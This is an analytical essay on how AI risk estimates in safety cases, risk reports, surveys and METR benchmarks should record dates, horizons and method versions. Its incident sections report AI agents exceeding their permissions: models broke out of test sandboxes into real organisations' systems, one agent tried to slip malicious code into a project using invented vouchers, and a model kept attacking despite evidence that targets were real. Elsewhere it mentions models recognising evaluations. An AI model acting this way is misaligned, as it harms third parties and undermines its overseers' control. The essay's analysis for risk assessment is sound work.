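# Dating and Versioning Risk Estimates in AI Safety Cases and Policy Documents

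## How probabilities of AI harm enter safety documents

AI companies, regulators and researchers publish estimates of how likely advanced AI systems are to cause severe harm, for example through a large cyberattack, an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control. A risk estimate gives the likelihood of a specified harm as a number ("2% within a year"), a range, or a verbal rating such as "very low". Companies use risk estimates to justify training or releasing a model, and governments draw on them when they write rules.

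A risk estimate applies to the models, safeguards and evidence that its authors considered, and in AI these can change within months. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (roughly, AI systems acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Any policy paper that quoted the older rating in July without a date was out of date within weeks, and its readers had no way to notice.

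### The documents and their readers

The British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument that uses evidence to show that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. The developer writes the case before a major decision, such as a release. Ideally, an independent party reviews it, and the board of directors or regulator making the decision relies on it.

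A safety case has to state an objective. Buhl and colleagues offer a numerical example, which requires the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths to stay below one in ten million. That figure is a limit, not an estimate of the actual risk, though the two look alike when the number is quoted alone.

In older industries, engineers maintain the safety case from early development until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases are mostly arguments that a system is safe at release. If they are right, the estimates in those cases also tend not to be updated afterward. Full safety cases for the systems that matter most may also be some time away. In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, judged that nobody could yet build one for models significantly more advanced than those available then.

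A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for all its most capable models, whereas a safety case concerns one system. In the framework, the company names in advance the capabilities that would make further development or release too dangerous without extra protection, and commits to adding that protection or stopping (Pistillo, 2025, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*). Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. Staff apply these policies, and outsiders use them to hold the company to its commitments.

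A developer's staff write a system card to accompany a model's release, and customers, researchers and journalists consult it for test results. A periodic risk report covers the whole company. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes one every three to six months, covering its models and safeguards as of a stated date, including some models that only its own staff use. Internal specialists draft the report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. It then goes to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. The public gets a redacted version. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI welcomed the added transparency but pointed out that these reports still rely largely on the company's reporting about itself.

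A regulatory filing is anything a law or official code requires a company to submit to an authority or publish, and regulators use it to check compliance. The same phrase can mean different things in a filing and in the company's other papers. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense in its policy, and addresses the definition in California's AI law in separate compliance documents. A writer who copies a likelihood of "catastrophic risk" from one document into the other is therefore applying it to a different harm.

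### Where the estimates come from

Some estimates begin as surveys, in which researchers put the same question to many specialists, who answer separately. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and the median answer to a question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%.

A forecasting panel is usually smaller, and its members see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a panel run as a tournament. Forecasters with strong track records gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the AI specialists gave 3%. The specialists' figure is about eight times higher, which is reason enough to record who answered.

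A quantitative risk model builds the figure out of parts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, each with the same four factors:

*expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success*

The researchers first estimated the factors for attackers without AI, then asked how those factors would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score on two hacking benchmarks. For one of the nine scenarios, nine cybersecurity experts gave two rounds of answers with a discussion in between. Language models playing the part of experts produced estimates on a larger scale. A simulation then repeatedly drew values for every factor to turn the separate estimates into a range of possible damage. In seven of the nine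 scenarios, the best AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk. The language models' estimates gave a lower total risk than the human experts' did, so a reader comparing two figures from this kind of work has to know whether people or language models made the estimates behind each.

The remaining source is a company's own judgement. For Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, staff weighed test results and monitoring against eight pathways by which a model could sabotage the organisation using it, and concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". The report also rates the risk from automated research and development as "very low". In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the independent evaluator METR traced this second rating mainly to an internal survey of 16 staff, and did not think the report adequately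 supported the conclusion. A company's rating can therefore be based largely on a small survey, which readers cannot tell from the rating alone.

### Words in place of numbers

Anthropic's February summary rates four categories of risk: two as "very low but not negligible", one as "very low" and one as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". It gives no probability for any of them. The report is more definite about the size of the harm than about its likelihood. For sabotage, it gives a rise of 50% or more as an example of a "very large increase" in the odds of a global catastrophe.

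Companies have reasons to avoid numerical risk estimates. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that there is no historical data on losing control of an AI system. They add that a score can hide uncertainty and look more precise than it is. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that people cannot even imagine all the relevant events in frontier AI, let alone assign probabilities to them, whereas a drug regulator generally knows which side effects to count. Companies also don't have to give numbers under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accepts verbal risk scores such as "moderate" and "critical".

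Murray and colleagues favour numerical estimates but advise against basing decisions on their exact figures at this stage. They argue for publishing the figures anyway because numbers help experts find the precise point on which they disagree, which is much harder when one says "low" and another says "moderate". So far, companies have published few such numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) checked whether frameworks express the risk a company will tolerate in numbers. One framework scored 10% on the criterion for a partly numerical statement, mostly for mentioning an intention to quantify, and zero on the criterion for a fully numerical one.

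These are reasons to avoid false precision, but a document can still say roughly what "very low" means. One reader may take the phrase to mean one in a hundred, and another one in ten million, the figure in Buhl and colleagues' sample objective. Both are normal uses of the phrase, and they differ by a factor of 100,000.

A verbal risk rating also needs a date, arguably more than a number does, because the wording can stay the same while the risk changes. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk from the models that Anthropic had deployed as of summer 2025. In February 2026, the company used nearly the same phrase for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview again rated the risk "very low", but added that it was higher than for previous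 models. Anthropic was right to add this, because the three ratings alone would suggest that the risk had not changed.

The word used for a risk can also change for reasons other than a higher central estimate. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the arguments in the August report support "very low" for the misalignment pathways Anthropic analysed, and that the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. Axios attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. The two accounts are compatible, since incidents can reduce confidence. But a reader who has only the word cannot tell whether the danger grew or confidence fell, which matters because greater danger calls for more safeguards and lower confidence calls for better evidence.

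### From a panel to a policy paper

An invented example shows how the details of an estimate get lost. In March 2025, a panel of ten security specialists considers AI models that solve about 40% of the tasks on a hacking benchmark and that the public can use with the developer's safeguards switched on. Each specialist estimates the chance that criminals will use such a model in an attack costing more than $1 billion within twelve months of its release. The median estimate is 2%, and individual estimates range from 0.1% to 15%.

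The organisers publish a research report in November 2025. They put the 2% in the abstract, the spread of answers and the wording of the question in an appendix, and the month of the panel in a footnote. People will then cite the 2% as a November figure. Readers miss warnings as easily as dates at this stage. Murray and colleagues put their warning in the executive summary, but a writer who takes one number from the results pages can still miss it.

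In February 2026 a developer prepares a safety case for a new model and cites the 2% as evidence that a very costly attack is unlikely. The new model solves 70% of the benchmark. The panel never considered anything like it, but the condition that would have exposed the mismatch appears only in the appendix. The developer may also be using an outdated version of its source. A day after publishing its *System Card: Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Anthropic corrected the findings it had attributed to Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the latest version of that group's report. METR (2026) released an original and an updated version of its review of Anthropic's February report, so a reference to just "METR's review" could mean either.

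Next, someone writes the summary of the safety case, and 2% becomes "low". On the developer's unpublished internal scale, "low" means anything under 5%. Summaries can differ from their source even when both are in the same document. Directly below its four February ratings, three of which say "very low", Anthropic wrote that it believed risks were "low" for each of its priority threat models. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), released on June 9, gave alignment risk as "low" in the executive summary and "very low" in the body. The company corrected the summary on June 25. Anyone who copied the summary's rating during those sixteen days would have seen no change when comparing it with the August rating of "low".

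In the example, a government consultation paper from late 2026 cites the safety case and states that developers consider major AI-enabled cyberattacks a low risk. The paper attributes the views of ten panellists to "developers", omits the $1 billion, the twelve months, the benchmark score and the spread of answers, and makes an opinion from March 2025 appear to date from 2026. Real summaries lose as much information in a single step. *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), a machine-written notice on a website of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, covers the August report without giving the old rating, the new rating or the date they describe. The site warns readers not to take its contents for the OECD's official views. The notice also attributes Anthropic's decision to keep an internal model unreleased to safety concerns,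 whereas Mowshowitz lists several possible reasons, including specialisation for internal work.

Most of the problems in the invented chain came from summaries that were fair but left out details. Hardly anyone misquoted a source. Suppose the panel meets again in June 2026 and its median rises to 6%, which is no longer "low" on the developer's own scale. The officials who wrote the consultation paper will not learn of the change, because nothing links their sentence to the panel.

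To use an estimate correctly, a later reader needs other information recorded with it. In the invented case, this includes the exact harm and the period the estimate covers, the people who answered, the model and safeguards they had in mind, the scale that defines any probability word, and a way to check for a newer estimate. The reader also needs a date, for which there are at least three candidates: March 2025, when the panel answered; November 2025, when the organisers published the result; and February 2026, when the developer relied on it.

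## The different dates of a risk estimate

In the invented example, a later reader most needs the elicitation date, March 2025. An elicitation date is when the people or model behind an estimate produced it. The publication date mainly reflects how long the panel's organisers took to write up their results. The date the developer cited the figure has no bearing on the estimate, though a reader of the safety case will probably assume that the 2% dates from then.

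Suppose the organisers also sent the specialists a pack of test results and attack statistics, and stopped adding to it on January 31. January 31 is then the evidence cutoff, the date after which nobody systematically considered new evidence. A panellist who read about a huge attack in February will still remember it in March, so some evidence from after the cutoff, up to the elicitation date, still affects the estimate, but unevenly.

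A report's coverage date is the date of the situation it describes, including which models were running, with which safeguards, and what the company was doing with them. People tend to treat it as the same as the evidence cutoff, which does little harm for a quick panel. In a company's report, the two can be weeks apart because staff keep studying the models after the coverage date, for example by using test results that arrive in July to assess the models that were running in June.

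The horizon is the period within which the harm would have to occur, here twelve months from the model's release. The review date is the day by which the estimate's owner has agreed to reassess it. Without one, people can keep relying on a judgement long after the reasons for it have ceased to hold. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used to give AI agents open internet access in its simulated hacking exercises, a risk it had considered acceptable with earlier models. In its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". In July 2026, some of the agents used that access to target real people and organisations.

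### What the number depends on

Most of these dates fit into one expression:

*P(E happens between s and t | evidence up to c, method version m)*

This is the probability that event E happens between s and t, given the evidence up to date c and version m of the method. In a company's report, the coverage date is part of the definition of E, because E refers to harm from the models and safeguards in place on that date. The elicitation date matters most when the method is human judgement, because specialists given the same briefing pack may answer differently in June than in March, while a formula with unchanged inputs gives the same result.

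A reader who sees the panel's 2% without E may apply it to cyberattacks in general, when the panel considered only those costing more than $1 billion. If the window is also missing, the reader cannot tell whether the estimate is 2% a year or 2% a decade. A 2% chance every year comes to about 18% over ten years, so confusing the two changes the estimate roughly ninefold.

Leaving out c causes trouble when news arrives quickly. If an estimate gives only its publication date, August 2026, readers can't tell whether it accounts for the security incidents that several organisations had disclosed in the preceding weeks. Writers are more likely to forget the method version because it seems like a detail for specialists. But if the organisers replaced half the panel or reworded the question before the median rose to 6%, nobody can tell how much of the rise reflects changes in the world rather than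 in the method.

Verbal ratings depend on the same things. Replacing 2% with "low" removes the number and leaves every other question about the estimate open.

### Fixed and rolling horizons

Suppose a forecaster wrote in January 2023 that an AI catastrophe had a 10% chance of happening within ten years. By January 2026 it has not happened, and someone wants to quote the figure. With a fixed horizon, the window still closes in January 2033, now seven years away. With a rolling horizon, the window always extends ten years from the present, so it now closes in January 2036.

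Fixed and rolling horizons are both common. The forecasting tournament on human extinction by 2100 used a fixed horizon. A safety case that limits the yearly probability of a disaster uses a rolling one, because the limit applies to each new year.

To see what is left of the 10%, one has to assume something about how the risk is spread over time. The simplest assumption is a constant hazard, which means that the chance of the event in the next year stays the same for as long as the event has not happened. The calculation then goes as follows:

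- The chance of getting through all ten years without the event is 0.9.
- The chance of getting through any single year is the tenth root of 0.9, or about 0.9895, so the yearly risk is about 1.05%.
- The chance of getting through the remaining seven years is 0.9 to the power 0.7, or about 0.929.
- The probability left in the original window is therefore about 7.1%.

If the estimate was *p* over *T* years and *t* years have passed without the event, the probability of the event in the remaining years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^((*T* − *t*)/*T*). The risk over a new ten-year window starting in January 2026 is still 10%, because the yearly risk has not changed.

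"10% within ten years", copied into a document in 2026, overstates the risk if the period still ends in 2033, as the forecaster meant. It is right if the writer means 2036 and the forecaster's hazard was constant. Neither the 7.1% by 2033 nor the 10% by 2036 is an update, because nobody has learned anything about the yearly risk. Both are calculated from the forecaster's January 2023 opinion and should keep that elicitation date.

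A constant hazard is convenient to assume but may be a poor fit for AI, because its capabilities keep growing. The table compares it with two alternatives. In one, the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the time since January 2023. In the other, the forecaster thinks it equally likely that the catastrophe is impossible and that it has a constant hazard amounting to 20% per decade. All three give a 10% probability for the original ten years.

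| Assumption made in January 2023 | Left in the original window (to January 2033) | New ten-year window (to January 2036) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 7.1% | 10% |
| Hazard growing in proportion to time | 9.1% | 15.5% |
| Even odds between "impossible" and 20% per decade | 7.0% | 9.7% |

If the hazard is growing, the rolling figure rises by more than half even though the forecaster has not changed their mind. An annual survey that asks about "the next ten years" can therefore show rising risk estimates from people whose views are stable. A survey that asks about the risk by a fixed year tends to show falling estimates, because each round leaves less time for the event.

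The last row of the table shows how little a quiet period should change the estimate. Three years without the catastrophe count slightly in favour of "impossible", but they lower the ten-year figure only from 10% to 9.7%. When an event is unlikely in any given year on every serious view, a few years without it are only weak evidence for one view over another.

Writing "by January 2033" instead of "within ten years" removes the ambiguity and has no drawback. Company ratings such as "very low" are harder to fix. If a company renews the rating with each report but gives it no end date, the rating in effect has a rolling horizon of unknown length, and a reader cannot do any of the arithmetic above.

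### When something was true and when someone recorded it

A standard way to handle facts that reach a database late is to store two times with each one. Valid time is when the fact holds in the world, and transaction time is when the database received it. A database that keeps both is called bitemporal.

Suppose an employee moves house on March 1 but doesn't tell the payroll office until April 10, so a payslip sent on April 1 goes to the old address. The office used the address it had on record, which was already out of date. Showing this later requires both the date of the move and the date the office learned of it. If a clerk overwrites the old address on April 10, the database will look as if the office knew the new one all along. A bitemporal database keeps the old entry, marks when it stopped being the accepted version, and adds the new one beside it.

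This makes it possible to ask both where the employee lived on April 1, as far as anyone knows today, and where the office believed on April 1 that the employee lived. The questions sound alike, but someone using a risk estimate wants an answer to the first kind, while someone judging whether the estimators did their job properly wants an answer to the second.

For a risk report, the coverage date is a valid time, and the evidence cutoff is close to a transaction time. A report can sensibly describe the risk in June using what its writers knew in August, as long as it states both dates.

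### Anthropic's pilot report of 2025

Anthropic's pilot sabotage report (2025) reviews the state of risk as of early summer 2025. On the first page, Anthropic gives an evidence cutoff of August 20 and says it finalised the text on October 26. Bowman and colleagues published the report on October 28, roughly four months after the period it reviews.

Staff completed the main draft and sent it to reviewers on August 20. They kept editing in response to the reviews, but mostly to clarify the situation as it had been, and they avoided adding new safeguards to the draft. That was the right choice, since including a safeguard from September would have made the summer look safer than it was.

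Anthropic did add a little later evidence. During outside review, it noticed that two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, showed signs of recognising when they were being tested. It mentioned this in a footnote as a warning that future models might subvert such assessments. The "very low" rating covers Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and explicitly excludes both newer models. Anyone who relied on the publication date and applied the rating to Anthropic's models of late October would therefore have been wrong even on the day it was published.

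The pilot report is less clear about its time horizon. Anthropic defines sabotage risk as the risk of misaligned actions that "contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes", but doesn't say how much later. The company also wrote that it understood the routes to disaster too poorly to agree on a precise probability. It is hard to see how anyone could agree on one without an end date, though setting a date would not have improved that understanding.

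### The coverage-date rule

Anthropic added coverage dates to its Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026. It now describes its models and actions as of a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic explained that its risk reports have to be more thorough than system cards and stay useful for several months, and that the new rule would spare staff from having to incorporate very recent changes at short notice. In the policy's introduction, Anthropic still promises information on the models "at the time of publication", which the new rule has made inaccurate.

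According to a footnote, a risk report may include information from after its coverage date, but Anthropic doesn't guarantee that this information is complete. Omissions therefore mean different things before and after that date. If a report with a coverage date of July 15 mentions no safeguard failure in early July, the reader can take this as a claim that the company knew of none worth reporting, but can't draw the same conclusion about July 20.

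Anthropic's rule on which models to include is bitemporal, meaning that it depends on two dates. An internal model is in scope if Anthropic was using it on the coverage date and has determined, by the time of publication, that it could pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports. The policy limits how old the coverage date may be but does not require an evidence cutoff.

### What happened in the thirty days

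The next report had a coverage date of July 15, and Anthropic published it on August 14, using all of the 30 days. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives both dates, while the story in Axios gives only the day of publication. This is the report in which Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. (It also revised its February rating for chemical and biological weapons.)

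Several security incidents became public between the two dates. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data.

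AISI disclosed its own incident on August 4, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

All of these disclosures came after July 15. The events' dates are more scattered, as the table shows for the incidents with Claude models. The table includes one incident that Anthropic disclosed only after the August report.

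| Incident | Happened | Found | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in an outside partner's hacking test | January 2026 | August | After August 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, in the same partner's tests | From April, and by July 23 at the latest | July 23–24 | July 30 |
| Mainly Claude Mythos 5, in AISI's test | July 25–28 | July 28 | August 4 |

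On July 15, then, Anthropic knew of none of these incidents, although at least one from January and one from April had already happened. AISI's had not yet begun.

### What date the "low" rating bears

Most people will date the rating August 14, but it covers Anthropic's models only as of July 15, so it excludes Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released later. Dating the rating July 15 would be misleading about the evidence, because Anthropic learned of the incidents it cited only after that date. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain, a report based only on what the company knew on July 15 might well have kept the old rating.

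The most accurate description includes both dates. The estimate is "low" for the models and safeguards as of July 15, based on evidence that runs into late July or August but is incomplete after July 15. The evidence certainly extends past July 28, since the report refers to AISI's incident, but Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of that incident when it published the report.

A risk estimate should take account of later evidence about the situation on its coverage date, but leave later changes to that situation for the next estimate. AISI's test therefore counts even though it took place after the coverage date, because Mythos 5 was already in use on July 15 and its conduct ten days later is evidence of what it was capable of on July 15. Similarly, an inspector who finds an old, rusted crack in a bridge on July 28 has learned something about the bridge on July 15. Anthropic stopped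 its cyber evaluations on July 23 and afterwards tightened its monitoring, but these new safeguards would have been a poor reason to give the models of July 15 a better rating.

Axios reported in a headline that Anthropic saw risks "rising". Anthropic's rating had risen, and the risk itself may have risen too, since more capable models had come into use. But some of the evidence for the higher rating concerned things that had been happening since April, when Anthropic still rated the risk of Mythos Preview as "very low". A graph of the ratings by publication date would show what Anthropic believed at each point, but the risk itself could have changed differently.

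Mowshowitz also complains about the 30 days, which he thinks would have been fine a year earlier but now seem like "quite a while". The events of that month support him. But Anthropic took the incidents into account, so in this case the rule made the rating harder to date without keeping recent events out of it.

Delays in finding incidents seem a bigger problem than delays in publishing. Anthropic took nearly three months or more to find the earliest of the three incidents it reported in July, and at least six months to find the one from January. AISI, whose security team noticed unusual traffic leaving its systems, took about three days. Part of Anthropic's case for a low rating is that its staff would probably notice dangerous behaviour. Mowshowitz replies that they did not notice the behaviour in these incidents until OpenAI's disclosure prompted them to look. Because incidents can take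 months to find, a statement that nothing serious had happened by July 15 remains provisional well into the following winter, regardless of the report's publication date.

A count of incidents therefore needs an evidence cutoff too. Anthropic's figure of three came from a search of 141,006 test runs. In a follow-up letter, US Rep. Casar's office asked what period those runs covered and whether the company could now affirm that there had been no other incidents. There had been at least one more. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) explained that the July search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. Anthropic did not know about the January incident when it gave the "very low" rating in February.

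Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the evidence. On July 30, it considered the three incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, largely because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that interpretation in the later assessment, after researchers reran Mythos 5 from points within the original transcript with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing, and to recklessness in pursuit of its task.

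The August rating falls between these two readings. The same assessment also includes better results for newer models. In a simulated test modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. So by the autumn the models of July 15 looked worse than they had in August, though their successors did better on this test. On Anthropic's schedule, the next risk report is due between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027. Until it appears, anyone who cites the "low" rating is citing a judgement made before both findings.

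## Identifying the version of a source and of its method

A citation such as "Grace et al., 2024" is often not enough to identify a risk estimate, because research groups repeat their surveys and revise their tests, then publish the new figures under the same name as the old ones. This has happened with two sources that writers on AI risk often quote, a survey of AI researchers and a measure of how difficult a task AI models can complete.

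### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2022 and 2023, with questions very similar to those of a 2016 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) reports on the 2022 and 2023 surveys and is the source of the widely quoted 5% median for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

The year in "Grace et al., 2024" is the year of the preprint. The surveyed researchers gave their answers in October 2023, and a journal published the paper in October 2025, so "Grace et al., 2025" refers to the same answers. AI Impacts also ran a survey in 2024, so "the 2024 survey" and "Grace et al., 2024" refer to different sets of answers.

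In the July 2025 forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) cited "Grace et al., 2024" for a median of about 5% and asked for other recent surveys, setting aside the 2022 survey as "a few years old". But the answers behind the 5% were already 21 months old, and only about 15 months newer than those from the 2022 survey. Grace replied that the results of the 2024 survey "should be out soon".

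| | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| When researchers answered | June 12 – August 3, 2022 | October 5 – 24, 2023 |
| Respondents | 738 | 2,778 |
| Conferences and journals sampled | 2 | 6 |
| 10% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | by 2029 | by 2027 |
| 50% chance of the same | by 2060 | by 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines could fully take over every occupation | by 2164 | by 2116 |

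A policy paper that gives 2060 as researchers' forecast for human-level AI is using the older survey, and the forecast in the 2023 survey is 13 years earlier. The choice of question makes a far bigger difference. Within the 2023 survey, the forecast is 2047 for "every task" and 2116 for "every occupation", although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues find the gap surprising and can't fully explain it. They note that only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and that the question about occupations came after several about particular jobs. The two forecasts also come from different subsets of the 2,778 respondents, with 1,714 answering about tasks and 774 about occupations.

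For extinction, too, the wording of the question affects the estimate more than the survey year does. In 2023 the median was 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by "future AI advances", and 10% for the same outcome caused by humans being unable to control advanced AI. Both medians were the same in 2022. Losing control is only one way in which AI advances could end humanity, so consistent respondents could not have given it the higher probability. The means were higher than the medians, at about 14% to 19% depending on the wording, because a minority gave very high answers, so a writer could accurately quote 5%, 10% or 19% from this one survey.

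AlexChalk doesn't say which question the 5% answers. In October 2023, the median researcher gave a 5% chance of such an outcome from AI advances in general, but the median for loss of control was 10%. The two figures together are noticeably less reassuring than the 5% alone.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, numbers the waves of its expert panel on AI. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers Wave 8, which repeated a question from the first wave, held in summer 2025. A wave's number identifies it but doesn't preserve the wording of its questions. For one early report, the experts estimated what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the "rapid" scenario best matched events. The average expert's estimate was 23%, which the report first described as a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The institute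 changed the text after readers objected, so earlier and later copies of the report describe the 23% differently.

### METR's time horizon

METR expresses an AI model's ability as a 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. "Horizon" here refers to the difficulty of a task, not to the period within which a harm would have to occur. The figure serves as evidence for estimates of what AI could do without supervision, but it is not itself a risk estimate.

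METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that METR updates as it measures new models, explains the procedure. People first complete a set of mostly software tasks under timed conditions. The AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

*chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)*

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is one half.

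METR released the original version, now called Time Horizon 1.0, in March 2025 with 170 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, describes a new version with 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The tasks it removed or changed generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that a model could exploit. METR also replaced the software that runs the tests.

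METR measured 14 of its 33 models again. It gives several reasons for leaving out the other 19: some were no longer available, some needed major technical changes, and some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. These are some of the results, in minutes:

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1, January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 release | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
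| GPT-4, November 2023 release | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Both columns cover the same models. Under version 1.0, GPT-4 appears to have improved by more than half during 2023, whereas under version 1.1 its two releases are nearly equal. The margins of error in the old figures were wide enough to allow for the two releases being equal, but someone who copied only the central figures would have reported progress that the newer test doesn't show.

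The trend became steeper because the older models' results fell and the newer ones' rose. METR summarises the trend as a doubling time, the time it takes for the longest time horizon to double. The growth per year in brackets follows from the doubling time.

| Trend measured from | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (3.6 times a year) | 197 days (3.6 times a year) |
| 2023 | 165 days (4.6 times a year) | 131 days (6.9 times a year) |
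| 2024 | 109 days (10 times a year) | 89 days (17 times a year) |

"According to METR" can thus refer to yearly growth of anywhere from 3.6-fold to 17-fold. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about the new version, presents the faster progress as its most relevant news and compares it with the old doubling time of seven months. But seven months is the doubling time for the trend since 2019, which barely changed in the new version. About half of the 65-day difference between the doubling times of 196 and 131 days comes from the new version, and the rest comes from starting the trend in 2023.

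News reports leave out these details too. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (February 25, 2026) gives a doubling time of roughly seven months without a version or starting year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (November 2026) attributes a doubling time of four months to METR's original plot, which showed seven. Four months is close to the figure since 2023 under version 1.1, so the report attributes version 1.1's figure to the original version.

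### A fix without a version number

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve. As METR explained in a technical note later that month, its software had penalised large values of *β* when fitting *h* and *β*, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, so its curve falls to 50% only near the longest ones, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at an even longer task length. Removing the penalty reduced the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less.

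METR recorded the fix in the dated log on its web page but did not give it a version number. It used the name "Time Horizon 1.1" for the tasks when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and still used that name for the current version on its page in August. METR can defend this, since the number identifies a set of tasks and the tasks had not changed. But "Time Horizon 1.1" now covers two sets of results, and a reader who finds only that label next to a figure can't tell which set the figure belongs to.

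Claude Opus 4.5 has had three time horizons as a result. The first was 4 hours 49 minutes, under version 1.0, and the second was 5 hours 20 minutes, in the January release of version 1.1. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the third, about 4.9 hours, taken from METR's data in October. The fix seems to have cancelled most of the increase from the new tasks.

One could object that this matters little, given the uncertainty. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written two days after the fix, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). A 20% cut is small compared with that interval. METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, and other reasonable decisions would have changed the result more than the fix did. For example, leaving out the publicly available tasks would have reduced the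 figure for Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

The objection is right that nobody knows what the model can do to within 20%, but it doesn't help someone who has to compare two figures or apply a limit. If a company had promised extra safeguards for any model above 14 hours, the fix could have moved a model from 15 hours to 12 and removed the obligation without any change in the model. The wide interval is also a strong reason to publish the version, because other people's calculations from the same data give different answers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting people's failed attempts raises the time horizons by 28–47%, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation tested. On that evidence, a figure for a single model depends more on the method of analysis than the trend does.

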